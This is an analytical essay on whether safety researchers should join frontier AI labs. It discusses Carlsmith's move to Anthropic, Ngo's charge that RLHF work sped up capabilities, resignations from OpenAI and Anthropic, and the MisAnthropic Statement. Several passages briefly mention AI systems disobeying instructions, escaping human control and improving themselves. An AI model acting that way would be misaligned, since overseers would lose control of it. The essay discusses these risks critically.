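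Carlsmith also thought that a person could do good inside a harmful company. Suppose a company adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe and its 5,000 employees contribute equally, so that each adds 0.0004 points. A safety researcher whose work removes 0.001 points does more good than harm. But if her decision to join attracts two engineers who would otherwise have stayed away, the three together add 0.0012 points and she has made things worse. Carlsmith accepted that a recruit should normally expect to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing, and that anyone who claims to be an exception has to allow for bias.

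### What Carlsmith conceded

Carlsmith's first doubt was whether the job itself would do much good. Many people think that most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions will not help much. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this view but still thought the work was worth trying, because an AI might do great harm while following badly written instructions, and because the instructions also affect whether power-hungry people can misuse the system.

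He agreed that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the field's talent, which could encourage everyone to think alike and make people reluctant to criticise the company. He said he was "mostly just biting the bullet" on making this worse. He had negotiated the right to write freely about AI, except that Anthropic would have to approve anything about his work there. He still expected informal pressure, and said he would treat it as a strong reason to leave if it stopped him from writing as he wished.

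Carlsmith also planned to live in a way that would let him resign, or see his Anthropic shares lose their value, without hardship. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of his post asked why he would take shares at all, since someone who evaluates Claude's character might one day have to conclude that further training was unsafe, and shares would give him a large financial reason not to.

When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he put the chance that the technology it was building would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thought that Anthropic itself could cause the disaster. He wrote that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. In his view, the plans amounted to getting lucky or getting AI to solve the problem, under intense commercial pressure and with no chance to learn from a fatal mistake. He did not think that medical or economic benefits justified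 the risk. He thought the only viable reason to build superintelligence was that somebody else would do it otherwise, and that a wiser world would forbid every company, including Anthropic, from trying.

But he did not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own, because some of its competitors seemed determined to go ahead regardless. He thought Anthropic might at some point be right to drop out of the race and turn to alignment research or campaigning, and he wished he were more confident that it would do so.

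One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that the essay read as "a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic" and that Carlsmith could do more good campaigning for a treaty. Most people who voted on this comment disagreed with it. Another reader replied that Carlsmith had weighed the arguments differently. But Carlsmith's concessions leave his case dependent on two predictions that a new employee can't check before joining: that others will build superintelligence anyway, and that Anthropic will behave better than they would when it matters.

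### From human feedback to ChatGPT

An older objection is that safety researchers have already sped up the technology they feared, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the main example. This objection does not depend on how any company behaves in future.

RLHF teaches a model to do things that people find easier to judge than to define. The model produces two answers, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. It gives each answer a score, and a bigger gap between two scores means a more confident prediction. In the standard formula, answers scoring 2 and 1 mean a 73% chance that a person will prefer the first. If people keep choosing the second, training adjusts the scores until the predictions match their choices. Developers then train the original model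 to produce answers that score highly. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, a model learns to imitate examples that people have written.

Christiano, Leike, Legg, Dario Amodei and two colleagues published a method for training AI on human judgements in 2017, while working at OpenAI and DeepMind. In their best-known demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such judgements, without anyone writing down what a good backflip was. For people worried about alignment, this was a small example of a machine that learned what its users wanted.

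OpenAI then applied RLHF to language models. In *What just happened?*, Ngo traces this work up to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. He argues that a far-sighted researcher trying to make AI as capable as possible would have done nearly everything in these papers. Christiano's theory of safe supervision, for example, relied heavily on the safety of imitating people, but the researchers added reinforcement learning because it worked better.

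A parallel project, WebGPT, let a GPT model browse the internet. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, remembers co-founder John Schulman explaining that this counted as alignment because a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the human feedback but dropped the unreliable browsing. Ngo believes ChatGPT also inherited much of WebGPT's code.

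At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving played a similar part. He had proposed debate as a safety method while at OpenAI, and he moved to DeepMind when its leaders were still sceptical of language models. According to Mallaby's account, quoted by Ngo, Irving knew that OpenAI had already trained models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He could not tell his new colleagues this, but he told them to raise their game. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He later led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which DeepMind presented as alignment research. Hassabis had thought the method was too easy to work, but after Sparrow he concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

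Anthropic's first paper, in 2021, described a general language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment". The company's researchers wanted to build a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They argued that alignment researchers once had a good excuse for working on narrow or theoretical problems, since no capable, general AI existed to study, but that this excuse no longer held now that there were language models. Ngo objects that they had to invent the assistant before they could train it to behave well, so they were not making an existing product safer. He finds it absurd to describe building the predecessor of Claude as tackling alignment directly.

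### Ngo's charge

Ngo calls this pattern, in which people with a goal end up producing its opposite, "pessimization". He blames "pragmatic alignment", his term for the community's habit of justifying work by its expected effect on AGI and rarely challenging anyone who misused such arguments. So many futures are possible that a clever person can imagine one in which almost any project reduces the danger, and by his account a researcher with a good salary and an exciting project will tend to do so.

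His main example is the "overhang", which builds up when people could make AI much more capable with existing resources but have not yet done so. Suppose companies can afford a training run 1,000 times larger than any so far. If they scale up tenfold every two years, they reach that size in six years, and researchers can study two intermediate generations on the way. If everyone holds back for six years, somebody may then make the whole jump at once. On this view, rapid progress now prevents a sudden and more dangerous leap later.

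The argument works only if the limit stays fixed. If the first impressive model persuades investors to build many more chip factories, companies might reach the thousandfold run in four years and carry on past it. Everyone would then have lost two years to the early progress, and there would be slack again.

Christiano made a version of the overhang argument for RLHF. In passages that Ngo quotes, Christiano wrote that avoiding RLHF would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would be faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He also thought it would be much better for the first transformative system to cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because there would be less room for a sudden expansion.

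Ngo replies that work done sooner usually lets people do more later, and that Christiano himself had argued that AI would gradually speed up its own development, so early gains should compound. People who used the overhang argument assumed that something else would limit progress, but in Ngo's account it was always something safety researchers had not yet started to speed up. Computer hardware was the best candidate, but ChatGPT helped draw enormous sums into AI. Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He adds that many of the same researchers now think AI could improve its own software explosively on existing chips. If they are right, building up that stock early was dangerous too.

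Ngo gives Sam Altman as an example of bad faith. He remembers Altman arguing around 2022 or 2023 that faster progress would reduce the hardware overhang. Altman then sought huge sums to build chip factories, which would enlarge the overhang. Ngo writes that he had avoided considering that Altman might not mean what he said. Ngo also admits that wanting money, prestige and closeness to power was a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

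He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he does not trust himself to make forecasts on that scale. He is sure, however, that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power. He advises people to choose as if they were deciding for a much larger group than themselves. One careful person might do some good by joining a reckless company, but if every careful person joins, they give the company its workforce and its reputation.

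The leader of Anthropic's team on supervising advanced AI discussed this with Ngo and tried to restate his view: even a researcher whose work is valuable gives the label "AI safety" credibility that other people can use for worse purposes. The harm is similar to that done by the invented researcher whose example attracts two engineers, and it would not show up in a list of her own papers.

### Was the effect small?

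Christiano has defended the work on human feedback since ChatGPT came out. According to Ngo, he does not think RLHF mattered much to ChatGPT's success, and thinks the effect would have been "very similar" if OpenAI had trained the model to imitate good conversations.

Ngo offers two pieces of evidence against him. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. And Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that Ngo says had no RLHF, gave fairly unhinged answers.

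The first result is less decisive than it looks. The sentence Ngo quotes from OpenAI refers to GPT-3, and his case depends on his added claim, for which he cites a chart in the paper, that this GPT-3 had already had supervised fine-tuning. A comparison with plain GPT-3 would show only that some training in following instructions helps a lot, which Christiano does not deny. Sydney is a single product, and it differed from ChatGPT in several ways, including its access to a search engine.

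For a cleaner test, researchers could train one copy of a model by imitation alone and another with human feedback as well, then give both to members of the public without saying which was which. If people came back to the two equally often, Christiano would be right about the product. Records of investment before and after ChatGPT would help show how much the product mattered.

Anthropic had a working assistant in 2022 and DeepMind had Sparrow, so somebody would probably have released a popular chatbot soon even if OpenAI had not. That supports Christiano's view of how much difference one researcher or one company made. But people motivated by alignment had also worked on the rival chatbots, using the same method, and the delay might have been much longer if the whole community had stayed out. Christiano could therefore be right about his own effect and Ngo right about the community's combined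 effect. We can't tell from the rivals' dates how long engineers outside the community would have taken.

Some people who replied to Ngo offered a less damning explanation, that capabilities were easier to advance. A researcher in Prague recalled that in early 2023 his group had noticed several easy ways to make language models more useful, such as giving them somewhere to write down their reasoning. The group published none of them and went on with its theoretical work. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding has improved since 2026. He said that researchers get almost no credit for steps they decide not to take. It is also much easier to show that a model has become more useful than to show that it has become safer, and that alone could cause a field full of sincere people to drift towards capabilities.

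Another participant answered that anyone who really expected AGI to kill them should find the sacrifice easy. Ngo thought a small group that rewarded restraint would do better in the long run than a large one that did not.

Documents from the time could help separate sincere mistakes from rationalisation. If researchers wrote down in 2019 or 2020 what would change their minds, readers could check whether they did change them when it happened. Ngo wants people to record this from now on. The best evidence about the past would be private notes and internal messages about why OpenAI built and launched ChatGPT. Ngo does not clearly remember how the team justified the launch. Public essays written afterwards, including his, are weaker evidence because the writers knew what had happened since and had reputations to protect.

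### Three departures

People who join a company to influence it can also leave, and their departures are some evidence of how much influence they had.

When Dario Amodei's group left OpenAI at the end of 2020 to follow its own vision, he said little in public about safety. OpenAI thanked him in a friendly announcement and said the group's new project would probably focus more on research than on products. OpenAI rebuilt its alignment work, partly by hiring Leike from DeepMind in 2021, and kept scaling up its models. Amodei's group founded Anthropic, which soon had products of its own. Ngo complains that Amodei's early work at OpenAI helped cause the race that Anthropic now says it must run.

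The second departure was angrier. In July 2023 OpenAI had set up a "Superalignment" team under Sutskever and Leike to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Sutskever left politely, but Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its members to other groups. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had much more to do, and promised to do it.

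OpenAI created a board committee on safety that month, and Altman sat on it until September. Leike joined Anthropic, and Schulman, who had taken over OpenAI's alignment work, followed him in August. So the main result was that senior safety researchers moved from one leading company to another.

Former employees won a clearer victory over the right to speak out. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and threatening to cancel their shares if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, had refused, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth. When the press reported the agreements that May, Altman said he was embarrassed, and OpenAI released former staff from them. Anthropic also had secret agreements of this kind. Carlsmith calls them bad and says the company has since dropped them.

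Kokotajlo's case complicates the advice never to join these companies. One participant in the debate about Ngo's essays was glad that Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI for a while, since his refusal mattered only because he had been there. Ngo agreed that insiders like himself and Kokotajlo had learned how powerful organisations behave, but he thought that most alignment researchers at OpenAI had become worse at dealing with them. He also declined credit for his own departure, saying he had left mainly because the team he worked with was closed.

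Jacob Coxon, whose resignation had set off arguments inside the companies in September 2026, was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He was a capabilities researcher who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. His posts drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He left Anthropic after only four months, before any of his shares vested, so he could say that he had nothing to gain from the company's valuation.

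Coxon said many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, whereas Anthropic understood it and raced anyway. In a post that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* quotes, he said Anthropic's people "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Carlsmith had accepted a very similar argument with reservations, but Coxon called Anthropic's position a "hubristic gamble" that a company should not be deciding on in its internal chat system, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic cut corners on safety to beat its rivals, but he feared that it would have to as the race grew tighter.

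People at Anthropic gave Coxon different answers. The company told the Associated Press that it was taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflicted. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Hubinger put the danger above 10% within ten years, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (Soares, 2026) says that when Amodei was asked on television whether AI could kill everyone, he answered that Coxon had not mainly been criticising Anthropic, and that Coxon rejected this reading almost immediately. Coxon's comments to Axios about safety gave some support to Amodei's reading, but his resignation posts did not, since they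 named both companies.

Hubinger's reply supports the case for working inside, since he could publicly contradict his employer's reassuring tone and keep his job. It also shows the limits of working inside. He had been at Anthropic for years, agreed with a man who was resigning in alarm, and could not point to a plan.

Within days Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Trent, a hostile critic, regards the timing and the warnings as marketing. A public resignation that set staff arguing probably added to the pressure on Amodei, but the attack on Hugging Face had already given him a reason to act, and nothing published shows which mattered more. Coxon thought the attack had made agreements between American companies more likely. In late November Anthropic also put off training its next model for at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO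 announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, and the delay gave him part of that, though only at one company and for weeks.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of prominent people published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. It says the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, but has weakened its promises and lobbied for rules that suit it. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

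Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, names the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks runs, as the coalition's organiser. In its own announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the nonprofit says only that it "joined" the coalition. But the website gives the nonprofit's email addresses for press and general enquiries, which supports Constantin's account.

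At least 80 well-known people had signed the petition by the first day, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They included Nate Soares of MIRI, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the founders of PauseAI and ControlAI, and Émile Torres, a longtime critic of the movement most of them belong to. Other signers were Geoffrey Irving, who had led the work on Sparrow; Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible; Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face; and Nobel laureates and leading mathematicians. The breadth of the list is good evidence of distrust, but some signers have AI companies of their own, and many would disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

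The charge about self-improving AI has the best support. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* explains that Anthropic's filing for investors described a "virtuous cycle", in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, as a possible competitive advantage. Tegmark contrasted this with Amodei's public warnings and urged investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones".

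Anthropic certainly weakened its safety promises in February when it gave up its commitment to pause, but the statement's claim that it did so "quietly" is harder to defend, because the company published the new policy and gave its reasons. The word fits some earlier changes better. Carlsmith noted complaints that Anthropic had relaxed a rule on protecting its models from theft so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to them, though he had not studied the matter and thought the choice might have been reasonable.

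The lobbying charge is the hardest for outsiders to check. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. A company can support a law in principle and object to particular clauses, so whether the charge is fair depends on which clauses Anthropic fought. Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith thought he might have pushed harder for regulation than the company had.

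Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment, but Amodei defended the company's "race to the top" that month. He wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but he thought the standard it was pulling others towards was still far too low. Amodei accepted that "we may want limits" on self-improvement and did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build new models entirely by itself. He did not say where the limit should be, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

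The statement acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but singles out Anthropic because the company sells itself as the safe choice. Its main accusation is therefore hypocrisy, and a reader could agree with all of it and still think Anthropic the least dangerous of the leading companies. But the accusation matters to someone choosing a job, because Anthropic's reputation for safety persuades many people who fear AGI to work there instead of outside the industry.

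Soares made a related argument on the day the shares began trading. He was certain that anyone who built a dangerous technology in order to do it more safely than competitors also had to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seemed to require it, and he thought Anthropic's leaders were not doing so. He was not certain that building the technology for that reason was wrong.

### A critique that starts with the defence

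On 29 November a LessWrong user called CA23 published a long assessment of what Anthropic seems to be trying to do. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers the strategy from the company's behaviour. Anthropic, on this reading, races to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pauses to spend its lead on alignment research, and then lets AI improve itself rapidly and gambles on a pivotal act. CA23 considers this deeply flawed, but first gives six points in its favour:

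- Making humanity permanently safe from AI is very hard, and few other people have set out a complete plan for it.
- If the risk of misalignment is negligible, the strategy might be the best available.
- People today are not especially moral, which could be a reason for Anthropic to gain power.
- Anthropic's models are obviously better aligned in everyday use than OpenAI's.
- Commercial success gives a company much more influence over policy.
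- Anthropic has probably made some of its competitors' safety practices better than they would have been.

The last three points are also reasons to take a job there, and critics of the company could accept all of them. Carlsmith would reject the second, since he thinks the risk of misalignment is high and expects to worry about it more than most of his colleagues do. The third will alarm people who signed the statement, because it defends what they accuse Anthropic of wanting.

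CA23's first objection is that any lead over rivals will be very short, probably less than a month. Even if AI made researchers ten times as productive, a month would give them only ten months' worth of work on a problem that the field has failed to solve in more than 20 years. By this estimate, Anthropic's decision to delay its next model by at least six weeks could use up its whole lead. Anthropic would then have to either let its rivals catch up or persuade them to wait as well, and a safety researcher inside the company has little control over which it does.
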